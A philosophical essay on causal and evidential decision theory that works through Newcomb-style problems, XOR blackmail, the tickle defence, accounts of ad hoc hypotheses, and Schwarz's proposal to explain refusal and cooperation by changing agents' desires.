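The hitchhiker's problem has the same structure as transparent Newcomb. Adding $1,001,000 to each of the hitchhiker's outcomes does not affect any comparison between them, and it makes the payoffs in the two problems match. Being left in the desert is then worth $1,000, the same as finding the second box empty and taking the $1,000. Being rescued and paying is worth $1,000,000, the same as leaving the $1,000 beside a full box. Being rescued without paying is worth $1,001,000, the same as taking two full boxes.

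Yet many people think the hitchhiker should pay and the agent facing two full boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the stories explain the difference. Death in the desert is vivid, and refusing to pay means betraying somebody who saved your life. We could remove the moral element by replacing the driver with an automatic vehicle that runs the same lie test and burns the money. Anyone who now thinks the passenger should keep her $1,000 was probably responding to gratitude in the original case, and that intuition is not evidence against CDT.

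### Two kinds of blackmail

In the blackmail case from the first section, agents who follow CDT and agents who follow EDT both pay the researcher to stop her virus. As in the hitchhiker case, both take what has already happened as given. Before the researcher made her prediction, both would have wanted to commit to refusing.

The two theories disagree about a different kind of blackmail. XOR is the logician's "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. In XOR blackmail, an agent has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is known to be honest finds out whether the rumor is true and predicts how the agent would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. She sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these is true:

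- The house has no termites, and the agent will pay on receiving the letter.
- The house has termites, and the agent will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains all this, and it has just arrived. Yudkowsky and Soares assume for simplicity that the predictor is never wrong.

An EDT agent reasons that if she pays, there are no termites and she loses only $1,000, whereas if she refuses, there are termites and she loses $1,000,000. So she pays. A CDT agent knows that paying will not get rid of any termites. If her credence in termites is p, she expects to lose $1,000,000p + $1,000 by paying and $1,000,000p by refusing, so she refuses.

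Paying is hard to defend here. A policy of paying doesn't change how often the house has termites. It only makes the agent pay whenever there are none. In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, an artificial trader thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the blackmailer demands $100 million. A trader that pays will receive the demand 99.6% of the time and lose an average of $100.2 million, including its losses from scandals, while one that refuses will lose an average of $0.6 million.

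The tickle defence does not help EDT here. The correlation between paying and having no termites comes from the predictor's rule for sending the letter, so it remains no matter how well the agent knows herself.

### Similar failures, different repairs

The table compares these problems with Newcomb's problem and the main blackmail case. In each problem listed after Newcomb's, the agent has already made the observation in brackets.

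| Problem | CDT's verdict | EDT's verdict | Assumption that drives the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | CDT: holding fixed what the act does not cause |
| Transparent Newcomb (sees the million) | Take both boxes | Take both boxes | Judging the act after updating on the full box |
| Parfit's hitchhiker (is in the city) | Do not pay | Do not pay | Judging the act after updating on the rescue |
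| Main blackmail case (has received the threat) | Pay | Pay | Judging the act after updating on the threat |
| XOR blackmail (has received the letter) | Do not pay | Pay | CDT: holding the termites fixed. EDT: treating the act as evidence about them, after updating on the letter |

If CDT goes wrong in the first four problems, the failures may need different repairs, even though all four could be called "Newcomb-style". Replacing CDT with EDT changes the verdict in Newcomb's problem but not in the next three, so paying the researcher doesn't depend on CDT's causal element. EDT also gets XOR blackmail wrong, where CDT was right to hold fixed what the act does not cause.

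It would not be enough for followers of CDT to stop updating, either. Suppose that the threatened agent does not update on the threat, but still compares her acts while holding the researcher's prediction fixed. Paying is at least $50 million better if the researcher has released the virus, and makes no difference if the researcher has not, so the agent still prefers to pay. The causal assumption is therefore sufficient for this verdict, though not necessary, since EDT also produces it. MacDermott and colleagues find that an "updateless" version of CDT would take one box in transparent Newcomb, but their version makes two changes. The agent ignores what she has observed, and she chooses a rule for acting instead of a single act, with the prediction depending on that rule.

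Even with both changes, an agent may still confess in the twin prisoner's dilemma. She observes nothing about her twin, so ignoring observations makes no difference, and her choice of rule does not physically cause her twin to have the same one. In MacDermott and colleagues' analysis, she cooperates only if she also counts her twin's rule as a logical consequence of her own, as FDT does. Soares and Fallenstein find a similar failure in a variant of the blackmail case, in which the researcher obtained the agent's source code before the agent could choose a plan. A version of CDT that chooses between plans refuses to pay in the original case but pays in this one.

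### From a diagnosis to new cases

Yudkowsky and Soares offer a more general diagnosis. When an agent imagines acting differently, she preserves too many of the correlations between her act and the world if she follows EDT, and too few if she follows CDT.

A diagnosis is more credible if it predicts failures in problems unlike the one that suggested it. For EDT, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a choice between $1 and $100 that involves no predictor. Very occasionally, a cosmic ray makes the agent do the opposite of what she would have done, and she then needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. If she believes she almost always takes the $1, then taking the $100 would be evidence that a ray had hit her and that she would end up $900 worse off. An agent who follows EDT therefore takes the $1, while one who follows CDT takes the $100. This supports the diagnosis, but the example depends on the agent's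 odd belief about herself. If she expected to take the $100, then taking the $1 would be the evidence of a cosmic ray, and EDT would recommend the sensible choice, the $100.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine asking a follower of CDT who has taken both boxes what would have happened if he had taken only one, given that the predictor is perfect. He says that he would have left with nothing, which supposes that a predictor who is never wrong has made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is a serious flaw, and that it also causes CDT's trouble with unstable problems, in which leaning towards any one act makes another look better. But in XOR blackmail, a follower of CDT imagines the same kind of mistake when he supposes that he could pay and still have termites, and this leads him to the right act.

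Schwarz does not accept that the two-boxer's answer is a flaw, at least when the predictor is fallible. If an ordinary box is empty and you take it, you get an empty box, and he thinks that is the natural way to understand the question. The diagnosis identifies what CDT's disputed verdicts have in common, but someone who thinks those verdicts are correct will not consider the common feature a defect.

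### How common the problems are

Even if CDT fails whenever somebody has predicted the agent, people who seldom meet predictors could follow it and lose very little. Soares (2014), in *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, argues that we meet them constantly. We reveal how we make decisions through facial expressions, tone of voice and habits that we do not fully control, and other people use this information to decide how to treat us. Their impressions need not be very accurate, as long as they are correlated with what we go on to do. When Soares worked at Google, he sometimes needed several team leads to approve a project, and he pitched it to each of them according to how he expected them to decide, which he counts as putting them in Newcomb-style problems.

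His most detailed example is a job interview. A candidate who is going to act boldly looks confident from the start, and one who is going to act timidly looks shy. The interviewer hires a candidate who looks confident, whether that candidate then acts boldly or timidly, and laughs at one who looks shy but acts boldly.

| | Candidate looked confident | Candidate looked shy |
|---|---|---|
| Acts boldly | $100,000 | −$10 |
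| Acts timidly | $100,000 | $0 |

Acting timidly dominates, so a candidate who follows CDT acts timidly. He therefore looked shy when he came in and does not get the job.

Suppose the candidate's look matches his later behavior with probability m. EDT favors acting boldly if m is above about 0.500025, which almost any correlation would satisfy. The threshold is this low because being laughed at costs only $10. If it were as bad as losing $50,000, m would have to be above 0.6. Showing that CDT and EDT disagree in everyday life therefore requires showing that people leak enough information given what is at stake, not just that they leak some.

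The candidate's knowledge also matters. In the example, he can't tell what impression he has made. If he saw in a mirror that he looked shy, EDT, like CDT, would recommend acting timidly. The interview would then resemble transparent Newcomb, and switching from CDT to EDT would not get him the job.

Estimates of how common Newcomb-style problems are also depend on the definition. Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems* includes every case in which a choice correlates with the outcome other than through its physical consequences. It suggests that voting may be the most realistic example, since a large electorate probably contains people who think like you. That definition covers many problems in which CDT and EDT recommend the same act. *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?*, a talk abstract, is about the cases where they disagree. It argues that these are rare, and that we can often deal with them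 by changing some other part of the problem's description instead of the decision rule.

How far CDT's failure extends may depend on the agent. MacDermott and colleagues say that people rarely meet exact copies of themselves, but that others can copy or inspect an AI system's code. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an artificial agent in a prisoner's dilemma with its programmers, who can predict its choice with 90% accuracy. In their example, both sides get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the programmers match the agent's choice 90% of the time, the agent averages 1.8 by cooperating and 1.2 by defecting. CDT could be reliable enough for most people and still be a poor choice for such a program.

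Schwarz disagrees with Soares about people, though less than it first appears. He says that the choice between Newcomb's boxes "practically never arises in worlds like ours", but allows that situations with the structure of blackmail or the twin prisoner's dilemma arguably come up a lot. In his reply about everyday trust, he grants that Newcomb-style problems might be common if people cared only about money, pleasure or years in prison, but people care about other things too. For example, according to CDT, someone who would rather suffer a scandal than give in to a blackmailer should refuse.

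Soares also says that honor and a sense of fairness change the payoffs, and that this is one reason people do well in such situations. He sees these concerns as tools that save people from the results of causal reasoning, while Schwarz counts them among the goals of a person who follows CDT. Both views can explain why decent people prosper, so more examples of decent people prospering will not settle the disagreement.

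A better test would be a situation where people care only about the stated payoffs. Soares mentions poker, which comes close, since most players want to win and feel no duty to be fair to their opponents. But a nervous player mostly gives away what cards she is holding, which she did not choose. Poker is a Newcomb-style problem only to the extent that her opponents can also read how she will respond to a raise.

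Soares also describes two acquaintances who behave unreliably, can't keep a job, and blame bad luck. He thinks they would do better if they became trustworthy, because they can't hide what they are like. But employers could also have learned about them from their past behavior. CDT already counts the damage that unreliable behavior will do to a person's reputation, so it could also recommend becoming trustworthy.

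## What makes a revision principled or ad hoc

A critic who has found a wrong verdict and the assumption behind it can usually revise CDT in several ways to avoid that verdict. In the blackmail case, she could add a clause that forbids paying, have the agent choose policies instead of acts, or give up CDT altogether. Each change can make the agent refuse to pay, so she can't choose between them based on this case alone. Scientists face the same problem when an experiment contradicts an otherwise successful theory, and philosophers of science have spent decades trying to say which ways of rescuing a theory are bad.

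### Ad hoc hypotheses in science

Karl Popper thought that scientists should leave their theories open to refutation. He considered it unscientific to save a refuted theory by "introducing ad hoc some auxiliary assumption" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*). He believed that one could recognize such an assumption because it could be tested only against the observation that had prompted it.

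His main example came from physics. Michelson and Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium in which physicists thought light travelled. They expected a light beam sent along the direction of motion to take longer than one sent across it, but found no difference. Lorentz and FitzGerald defended the ether theory by supposing that objects contract in the direction they are moving, by just enough to cancel the expected delay. As Schindler recounts in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, Adolf Grünbaum showed that this hypothesis had another testable consequence, which a later experiment refuted, and Popper conceded the point. But Einstein had called the hypothesis ad hoc and Lorentz admitted that it looked artificial, so something other than untestability must have bothered them.

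Lakatos, in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, distinguished three senses in which a change to a theory can be ad hoc:

- It predicts nothing new.
- It predicts something new, but none of the new predictions come true.
- Some of its new predictions come true, but it belongs to a patched-up series of changes with no idea connecting them.

He suspected that much of the social psychology of his day was ad hoc in the last sense. Researchers kept adjusting their theories after the fact, and statistical techniques gave them a supply of small successes.

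Another popular view is that a hypothesis is ad hoc if its only support is the observation that prompted it. Schindler objects that the discovery of Neptune is a counterexample. Adams and Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by supposing another planet nearby. Until astronomers saw Neptune, those irregularities were the only evidence for it, yet there is no sign that anyone considered the hypothesis ad hoc.

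On Schindler's own account, a hypothesis introduced to save a theory is ad hoc if neither that theory nor accepted background theories give good reason to believe it. Newtonian mechanics did give a reason to believe in Neptune, because it implies that an unseen planet would pull a known one off its expected orbit. Lorentz's theory gave no such reason to believe in the contraction. He had to assume that molecular forces change with motion in the same way as electrical forces, and he admitted that there was no reason to assume this.

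Smid (2022), in *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions*, gives a definition meant to cover philosophy as well. A solution is ad hoc if it fails to diagnose the problem or has no good explanation behind it, provided it is reasonable to demand both. Suppose our theory is that all bread nourishes, and then people in a French village die after eating bread. We could say that all bread nourishes except the bread in that village that month. This is true, but it would not explain why those people died. If we say instead that the bread contained ergot, which is poisonous, we have explained the exception.

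### Judgements in place of observations

No observation can confirm a verdict in decision theory. One-boxers and two-boxers both expect a two-boxer to find the opaque box empty, so finding it empty doesn't show who is right. The data are judgements about cases, such as the judgement that someone who may have the smoking lesion might as well smoke. These are worse data than observations because people disagree about them, a vivid story can sway them, and someone who has defended a theory for years may judge new cases by it. This is presumably why *Egan and Agents*, a paper on revising EDT, appeals to informal polls of philosophers who had not studied decision theory.

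Mathematics is a better comparison than physics, since mathematicians also revise their claims without observing anything. Lakatos's best-known example was the claim that in any polyhedron, the number of vertices minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The rule fails for a solid shaped like a picture frame. We could restrict it to polyhedra without holes, but that would exclude some solids for which it holds, such as a cube with a square hole drilled straight through it, which has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 10 faces (16 − 24 + 10 = 2). We could also restrict it to the polyhedra for which it holds, but then no counterexample could refute it because it would have no content.

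Lakatos recommended finding the step in the proof that the counterexample breaks. A critic of CDT can likewise find the assumption that produces the bad verdict, but she then needs a reason to change it. The philosopher Igor Douven, whom Smid quotes, gives a standard for such reasons in his work on a paradox about knowledge. The reason can't just be that the change solves the paradox, and it must have an informative connection with the concepts involved. In decision theory, those concepts include acts, beliefs, desires and what an agent can control.

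### Six tests

The list below is not a standard one. It combines these accounts with complaints that decision theorists make about one another's proposals, and a reader could dispute any item on it. A revision of a decision theory is more principled to the extent that:

1. we can state it without naming the case that prompted it;
2. there is a reason for it that would stand if nobody had thought of that case;
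3. nobody has to retune it from one case to the next;
4. it gives verdicts on new cases;
5. it deals with the problem as posed;
6. it keeps the verdicts that were already right, or explains why we should give them up.

A revision can be ad hoc even if it doesn't name the case it was designed to handle. The rule "Follow CDT except where its verdict is wrong" doesn't mention blackmail or boxes, and it keeps every correct verdict. But we can't apply it to a new problem without already knowing the answer, and there is no reason behind it.

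It is debatable how strong a reason a revision needs. Smid describes a similar dispute about set theory, whose modern axioms replaced a simpler principle that led to contradictions. Some philosophers call the axioms ad hoc because avoiding the contradictions seems to be their only justification. Penelope Maddy replies that it is enough for axioms to be simple, powerful and, as far as anyone knows, consistent. A decision theorist could defend a decision rule in the same way. But set theorists agree about most of the results they want from their axioms, whereas decision theorists disagree about which verdicts a rule should give.

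Retuning can be hard to notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the simplest formula for CDT, which weights each outcome's utility by the plain credence in its state, gives results that depend on how we divide up the states. In Newcomb's problem, we could choose "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", with credences of 0.99 and 0.01 whichever act we are evaluating. One-boxing is then worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. If we instead choose "the million is there" and "the million is not there", two-boxing is better by $1,000. Anyone who could choose new states for each problem could get whichever verdict they liked. Lewis prevented this with a general rule that a state must be a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her acts. Whether the prediction is right depends on what she does, so it cannot be a state.

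Defenders of CDT also have to meet this standard. Schwarz's claim that CDT has no problematic verdicts when "properly spelled out" is convincing only if he would spell it out the same way in every problem. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT needs no ad hoc adjustments is worth checking in the same way.

A verdict on a new case is a useful test of a theory because it might be implausible, as EDT's advice to pay in XOR blackmail was. The case doesn't have to be recent. *On Novel Facts* points out that we want to give Newton credit for deducing Kepler's laws, though astronomers already knew them. Likewise, a revision designed for blackmail gains some support if it also gets an older problem right, as long as nobody shaped it to fit that problem. The test is fallible because people who like a theory may come to find its new verdicts plausible, and no measurement will correct them.

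A philosopher can also avoid a bad verdict by changing the agent's desires, beliefs or options, but the agent in the original problem still needs advice. Sometimes, though, the original problem may be flawed. Isaac Levi argues that someone who is deliberating has no credences about which act she will perform. If so, Newcomb's problem rests on a mistake, and we would be right to reject it instead of solving it. Joyce replies that a deliberating agent can sensibly have such credences, and that CDT doesn't need them.

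The requirement to keep correct verdicts is the most contentious, because people disagree about which verdicts are correct. For example, one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether a revision of EDT that recommends two-boxing loses a correct verdict or fixes a wrong one.

### Whether it matters that a case prompted the revision

One could object that this approach misunderstands how philosophy works. We test our principles and our judgements about cases against each other. When they conflict, we give up whichever we are less sure of, and we continue until everything fits. John Rawls named the result reflective equilibrium. If this is the right method, removing a wrong verdict about a case is a good reason to change a theory. Bertrand Russell thought that even in mathematics we believe some premises mainly because of their consequences.

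If revising a theory because of a case were ad hoc, CDT would be ad hoc, because it is itself a revision prompted by cases. Nozick used Newcomb's problem to show that the dominance principle could conflict with maximizing expected utility as theorists then calculated it. Stalnaker suggested using the probabilities of conditionals to reconcile the two principles in that problem. Much of CDT's later support also came from cases. *Egan and Agents* repeats Huw Price's variant of the smoking lesion case, in which Coco loves chocolate and the bodily state that precedes his migraines makes him crave it. CDT recommends eating the chocolate, as most people would, and EDT seems to recommend against it.

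The reply is to separate how someone found a revision from what supports it. Stalnaker found his formula by thinking about Newcomb's problem, but one can argue for CDT without mentioning boxes or predictors, on the ground that a good decision aims to produce a good outcome rather than evidence of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites a 2024 result by Nielsen that only CDT respects the value of information, roughly the principle that an agent should never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. Representation theorems are less helpful, because Joyce proved a general one that yields either CDT or EDT, depending on how we interpret its probabilities.

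Lakatos thought that the way a theory grows matters when we assess it, so we can't keep discovery and support entirely apart. One reason to agree, which Schindler attributes to Peter Lipton, is that people who already know the result they need are tempted to force their theory to fit it. So a revision's origin can be a good reason to inspect it closely, and the six tests are one way to do that.

Reflective equilibrium also does not make every revision that fits a case equally good. The judgement that the agent should refuse to pay the blackmailer supports the added clause, but it equally supports every other revision on which the agent refuses. Choosing between these revisions requires other cases or general reasons, which someone seeking reflective equilibrium would also want, and the added clause has no support from either.

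*Egan and Agents* shows how someone might start from cases and then look for a separate reason for a revision. Medical cases like Coco's count against EDT, and the philosopher Andy Egan has described a case that seems to count against CDT. The paper keeps EDT's formula but gives a background fact the same probability under each act whenever EDT would otherwise mislead the agent. Coco's choice won't affect whether he is about to have a migraine. If he is about to have one, EDT misleads him when he imagines refusing the chocolate, because it has him estimate that he probably isn't. If he isn't, EDT misleads him when he imagines eating it, because it has him estimate that he probably is. Either way, he can't compare the two acts without relying on one misleading estimate.

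This argument would apply beyond the original cases, to any fact that is correlated with an act but not caused by it. But it requires Coco to hold fixed whatever his act doesn't cause, which is the idea that defenders of EDT reject. The paper admits that it borrows this from CDT, but claims that doing so is in the spirit of EDT.

An ad hoc revision may still be correct. Schindler notes that Planck introduced the quantization of energy ad hoc, to account for the radiation of hot bodies, and that physicists then worked for decades to find a theory that explained it. A decision theorist who is sure that the agent should refuse the blackmailer could likewise adopt the added clause while she looks for a rule that explains it.

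### The tickle defence as an example

The tickle defence, which Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s, is a useful example because it leaves EDT's rule alone and adds a claim about what agents know. Suppose that a cause C produces both a sign S and an effect E. Someone who already knows whether C is present learns nothing more about E from the sign:

P(E | C & S) = P(E | C)

A common cause C "screens off" one of its effects, S, from another, E, if S gives no further evidence about E once C is known. Eells argued that in Newcomb's problem the agent's beliefs and desires are a common cause of her choice and the prediction. If she knows what they are, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction.

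For example, suppose that the predictor looks for an inclination to one-box and fills the opaque box exactly when it finds one. Half of people have the inclination, and 99% of them take one box, while 99% of the others take both. An agent who knows nothing about her own inclination thinks the million is 99% likely to be there if she one-boxes and 1% likely if she two-boxes, so under EDT she should take one box. But if she notices that she has the inclination, she is certain that the million is there, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. If she notices that she lacks it, one-boxing is worth nothing and two-boxing $1,000. Either way, EDT now favors taking both.

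We can state this defence without mentioning boxes or cigarettes, and screening off is a familiar idea that applies far beyond decision theory. EDT also gives a reason to use self-knowledge, since it requires agents to take account of all their evidence. But it gives no reason to think that agents choose on the basis of their beliefs and desires and know what those are, both of which Eells's defence requires.

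The history of the defence raises some suspicion of retuning. Paul Horwich objected that an agent might know her beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce her choice. If she doubted that she maximizes expected utility, for example, her choice could still give her evidence about the prediction. Eells answered with a dynamic version, in which the agent keeps learning about herself while she deliberates. Both versions rest on the same idea, so this is not the disconnected patching that Lakatos complained of. But the second version requires the agent to know more about herself, and the main reason for adding that requirement is that EDT would otherwise give the unwanted verdict.

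The defence does extend to new cases. Coco can notice his craving, conclude that a migraine is probably coming, and eat the chocolate. But the defence does not help with XOR blackmail, so it answers only some of the counterexamples to EDT.

The tickle defence does worst on the test of whether it deals with the problem as posed. In the smoking lesion case, Eells can say that an agent who knew her own desires would not treat smoking as evidence of cancer, but that is a different agent from the one in the original problem, for whom EDT still recommends abstaining. A defender could reply that a rational agent would know her own desires, but failing to notice a motive is not obviously irrational. The tickle defence is principled as an account of what self-aware agents should do, but as a defence of EDT for everyone it relies on the assumption that agents know their own desires, which has little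 support beyond the verdicts it produces.

Whether the defence keeps EDT's correct verdicts depends on which verdict is correct in Newcomb's problem. Eells was happy for EDT to recommend two-boxing, but many people favor EDT because it recommends one-boxing. They would like to apply the defence to smoking but not to Newcomb's problem, so they need a reason to treat the two differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Huttegger developed a recent version of the defence and noted that EDT and CDT may still disagree if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than she does. A one-boxer could use this to argue that the defence works for a smoker, who can detect her own craving, but not in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor sees something that the agent can't.

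Howard Sobel argued that even when EDT recommends the right act, it does so for the wrong reasons. The smoker who follows EDT smokes because she has noticed her craving, so smoking would give her no further bad news. If she had not noticed it, she would have abstained, although smoking would have been just as harmless.

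## Changing what the agent wants

The tickle defence keeps EDT's rule and changes what the agent knows. In 2018 Schwarz suggested similarly keeping CDT's rule and changing what the agent wants. He was answering an objection from evolution. If our ancestors often faced situations like blackmail and the twin prisoner's dilemma, we might expect natural selection to have favored people who refuse to pay and who stay silent. Schwarz replied that such people could still be following CDT. If someone is so proud that he would rather be ruined than give in to a blackmailer, then refusing has better effects by his own standards. Likewise, staying silent has better effects by a prisoner's standards if she cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own.

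Schwarz still thinks a selfish agent should pay and confess. But if he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build one that follows CDT and cares what happens to others.

### How much pride it takes

In the main blackmail case, the agent loses $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses. Suppose it also has pride, and minds giving in as much as losing another c million. Paying is then worth −100 − c and refusing is worth −150, so the agent refuses only if c is above 50. If the virus would do $400 million of damage instead, c has to be above 300. In general, pride has to outweigh the difference between the damage and the demand. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens $1,000,000 of damage, so the agent's pride would have to be worth more than $999,000.

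An agent whose pride is worth 60 therefore refuses when the damage is 150 and pays when it is 400. A blackmailer who learns how proud the agent is can still get the 100 by threatening more than 160 in damage.

Pride protects the agent only from blackmailers it deters. Against someone who attacks regardless, the proud agent loses 150 instead of 100. It won't regret this, because with a pride of 60 it would have valued paying at −160, but it is still 50 worse off in money. Over many encounters with perfect predictors, pride saves money if fewer than two thirds of blackmailers attack regardless. When the damage is 400, that limit falls to a quarter.

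Schwarz also mentions a different desire, a vengeful streak. Suppose the agent values each dollar the researcher loses at v dollars. If it refuses, each loses 150, which the agent values at −150 + 150v. If it pays, she gains the 100 it loses, which it values at −100 − 100v. It refuses if v is above 0.2, so even mild vindictiveness is enough. But such an agent would also spend $20 million to cost her $100 million when she hadn't threatened anyone, unless its vengefulness is limited to blackmailers.

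### How much concern it takes

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a prisoner who cares equally about both sentences wants to minimize the total. If her twin stays silent, the total is 2 years if she is silent too and 10 years if she confesses. If her twin confesses, the total is 10 years whatever she does. Schwarz calls silence the dominant option, but it is only weakly dominant, so a prisoner who is certain that her twin will confess has no reason to prefer it.

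Most people care less about others than about themselves. Suppose that a prisoner gives each year of her twin's sentence a weight of w, where a year of her own has a weight of 1. For any w below 1, she prefers to confess if she is sure that her twin will. If w is between 1/9 and 1, she prefers silence if she is sure that her twin will be silent. If she is unsure, her preference for such a w depends on how likely she thinks her twin is to stay silent.

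| Weight on the twin's sentence | She stays silent if her credence in her twin's silence is above |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | never |
| 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 42% |
| 0.75 | 18% |
| 1 | 0% |

The weight she needs also depends on the prison sentences. Suppose a prisoner who stays silent alone gets 12 years instead of 10. Silence then no longer dominates, even with full concern, because if the twin confesses, the total is 12 years when she is silent and 10 when she confesses. But in Soares and Fallenstein's dilemma between a program and its programmers, any weight above 0.5 makes cooperation better whatever the other side does.

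Pride and concern for others make no difference in transparent Newcomb, where nobody is threatening the agent and nobody else's prison sentence is at stake. Schwarz accepts that the agent he would build still takes both boxes there and in the original Newcomb problem.

### Whether this solves the same problem

The critic who replied to Schwarz's post objects that changing the agents' desires doesn't solve the original problems, because those desires are part of the problems. In the critic's view, Schwarz has replaced them with different problems that CDT gets right. The critic compares this to winning at chess by declaring that the opening position is a win.

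Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999) similarly argue in *Models and Reality* that people who care enough about each other can rationally cooperate in what looks like a prisoner's dilemma, but that the game is not a prisoner's dilemma if the players' utilities are part of what defines it.

The objection succeeds against anyone who offers pride as advice to the original agent, who has none. But Schwarz brings in pride only to explain how people who refuse could be following CDT.

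The critic also objects that each case needs its own adjustment, pride for blackmail and concern for the twin. The two adjustments also work against each other. Suppose the threatened agent cares about the researcher as much as itself. Paying only moves $100 million from the agent to the researcher, while refusing costs the two of them $300 million in total. The agent now prefers paying by $300 million instead of $50 million, so it needs six times as much pride to refuse. Similarly, a vengeful prisoner has one more reason to confess, because confessing lengthens her twin's sentence.

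Finally, the critic argues that if some problem still defeats CDT even after we change the agent's desires, the theory has a serious flaw. Transparent Newcomb looks like such a problem. We could give the agent a third desire, such as an aversion to the shame of taking the extra $1,000 that outweighs its desire for the money, and it would then take one box. But someone could replace the $1,000 with a larger sum. Whatever the agent wants, we can describe a new Newcomb problem that offers it as the prize, and an agent who follows CDT will take both boxes. Schwarz thinks the agent should take both, so he won't see this as a flaw.

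The prisoner's dilemma is different, because full concern on both sides always eliminates it. In any prisoner's dilemma, each player's favorite outcome is the one where she alone defects, and her least favorite is the one where the other player alone defects. Two prisoners who care only about their total prison time rank all the outcomes in the same order, so by their own preferences they cannot be in a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the sentences are. They can still fail to coordinate, for example when each is certain that the other will defect.

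A commenter on Schwarz's post worried more broadly that adding things to the utility function erases the distinction between goals and strategies and leaves no standard for judging decision theories. Schwarz answered the commenter's other points but not this one. If we may choose an agent's desires to fit the verdict we want, we can make CDT recommend any act by supposing that the agent wants to perform it. To avoid this, we need evidence from outside the disputed case that agents have these desires, or an independent reason for them to have them.

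### Why agents might have such desires

Economists and philosophers have looked for such reasons. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, points out that a blush can embarrass people by giving away a lie, but being known as a blusher is a great advantage when they need to be trusted. In his model, people have the tastes they do because those tastes help them stick to plans that will later look unattractive. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, describes how Frank later applied this idea to the emotions. Guilt keeps people from cheating when they would gain by it, and anger makes them punish cheats even when they lose more than they gain by doing so.

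The ultimatum game is a simple example. A proposer suggests how to divide €4, and a responder accepts or rejects. If she rejects, neither gets anything. A responder who wants only money accepts €1 because it is better than nothing, and a proposer who knows this offers her no more. But if the proposer knows that she would angrily reject anything below €2, he does best to offer €2. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, call such behavior "rationally irrational", because being committed to rejecting low offers earns her more money, even though she would lose money by actually rejecting one.

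Their trust game resembles Parfit's hitchhiker. The first player can keep €3 or give it to a second player, which doubles it to €6. The second player then decides how much to return. If she cares only about money, she returns nothing, so the first player keeps his €3 and she gets nothing. If he knows that she would feel bad about returning less than €4, he hands over the money and ends up with €4, and she keeps €2. A hitchhiker gets her lift in the same way if she would rather pay the driver $1,000 than feel guilty about not paying.

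All of this depends on other people being able to see the desire. Suppose that proposers in the ultimatum game can't tell who is proud, but know that a share p of responders would reject €1. Offering €1 earns a proposer €3 × (1 − p) on average, and offering €2 earns him €2, so he offers €2 only if p is above one third. Every responder then gets €2, proud or not. If p is below one third, he offers €1, which the proud reject and the others accept. A responder with hidden pride therefore never earns more than a selfish one, and sometimes earns less. Akdeniz and van Veelen acknowledge that someone who only seemed committed could have an advantage. They suggest setting this difficulty aside and looking at how people behave, since people do reject unfair offers and return money entrusted to them.

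In the indirect evolutionary approach, agents act on their preferences, and the material results determine which preferences spread. Torsell uses this approach in *Egalitarianism and Evolution* to study whether a dislike of inequality can survive in competition with selfishness.

One of two other books Schwarz recommends is *Ruling Passions* (Blackburn 1998). Blackburn uses game theory, along with guilt, shame and other moral emotions, to explain human motivation, and asks whether ethics conflicts with our passions or grows out of them. If it grows out of them, a person who refuses a blackmailer may be acting on what she cares about, as Schwarz's proposal requires.

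The other is Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract*, though it explains cooperation by correlation (like tends to meet like) rather than starting from desires. Using Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs again (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 and 0 if only one defects), suppose everybody meets their own type with probability r, and otherwise meets a random member of a population in which a share p cooperate. Cooperators average 2r + 2p(1 − r) and defectors average r + (1 + 2p)(1 − r), so cooperators do better whenever r is above one half, whatever p is.

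Nobody in that model needs to care about anyone else. Barrett and colleagues suggest connecting it to desires by reading Skyrms as explaining why people value things other than their own material gain. If players care enough about others, a prisoner's dilemma becomes what Skyrms, in a Tanner Lecture, calls Prisoner's Delight, a game where cooperating is better for you whatever your partner does.

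But Barrett and colleagues doubt that the evidence supports the evolutionary story. Early humans lived in small bands, so they would hardly ever have played a prisoner's dilemma only once. Barrett and colleagues also suggest that people may instead cooperate in laboratory versions of the game because they think the other player is just like them and will do whatever they do. They regard this reasoning as confusing correlation with cause. If that is why people cooperate, they are reasoning more like followers of EDT than like followers of CDT who care about their partners. We therefore can't tell from the fact that people cooperate whether Schwarz has explained it correctly.

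It is also unclear whether an agent with Frank's emotions still follows CDT. She does if anger is a desire that she weighs against her other desires, as in the sums above, but not if anger stops her from weighing anything. Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, read Frank as committed to a version of David Gauthier's "constrained maximization", on which agents keep to cooperative dispositions even when they would do better by breaking them. Constrained maximization changes the rule for choosing, and Ross and Dumouchel think critics have raised devastating objections to it.

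### Looking for one general trait

A defender of Schwarz could answer the charge of retuning by finding a single trait that works in every case. Economists have proposed one, inequity aversion, for other purposes. In the version by Fehr and Schmidt that Akdeniz and van Veelen describe, a person loses α units of utility for every unit by which someone else is ahead of her, and β units for every unit by which she is ahead. If she accepts an offer of €1 out of €4, the other person keeps €3 and she is €2 behind, so accepting is worth 1 − 2α. She rejects the offer if α is above 0.5.

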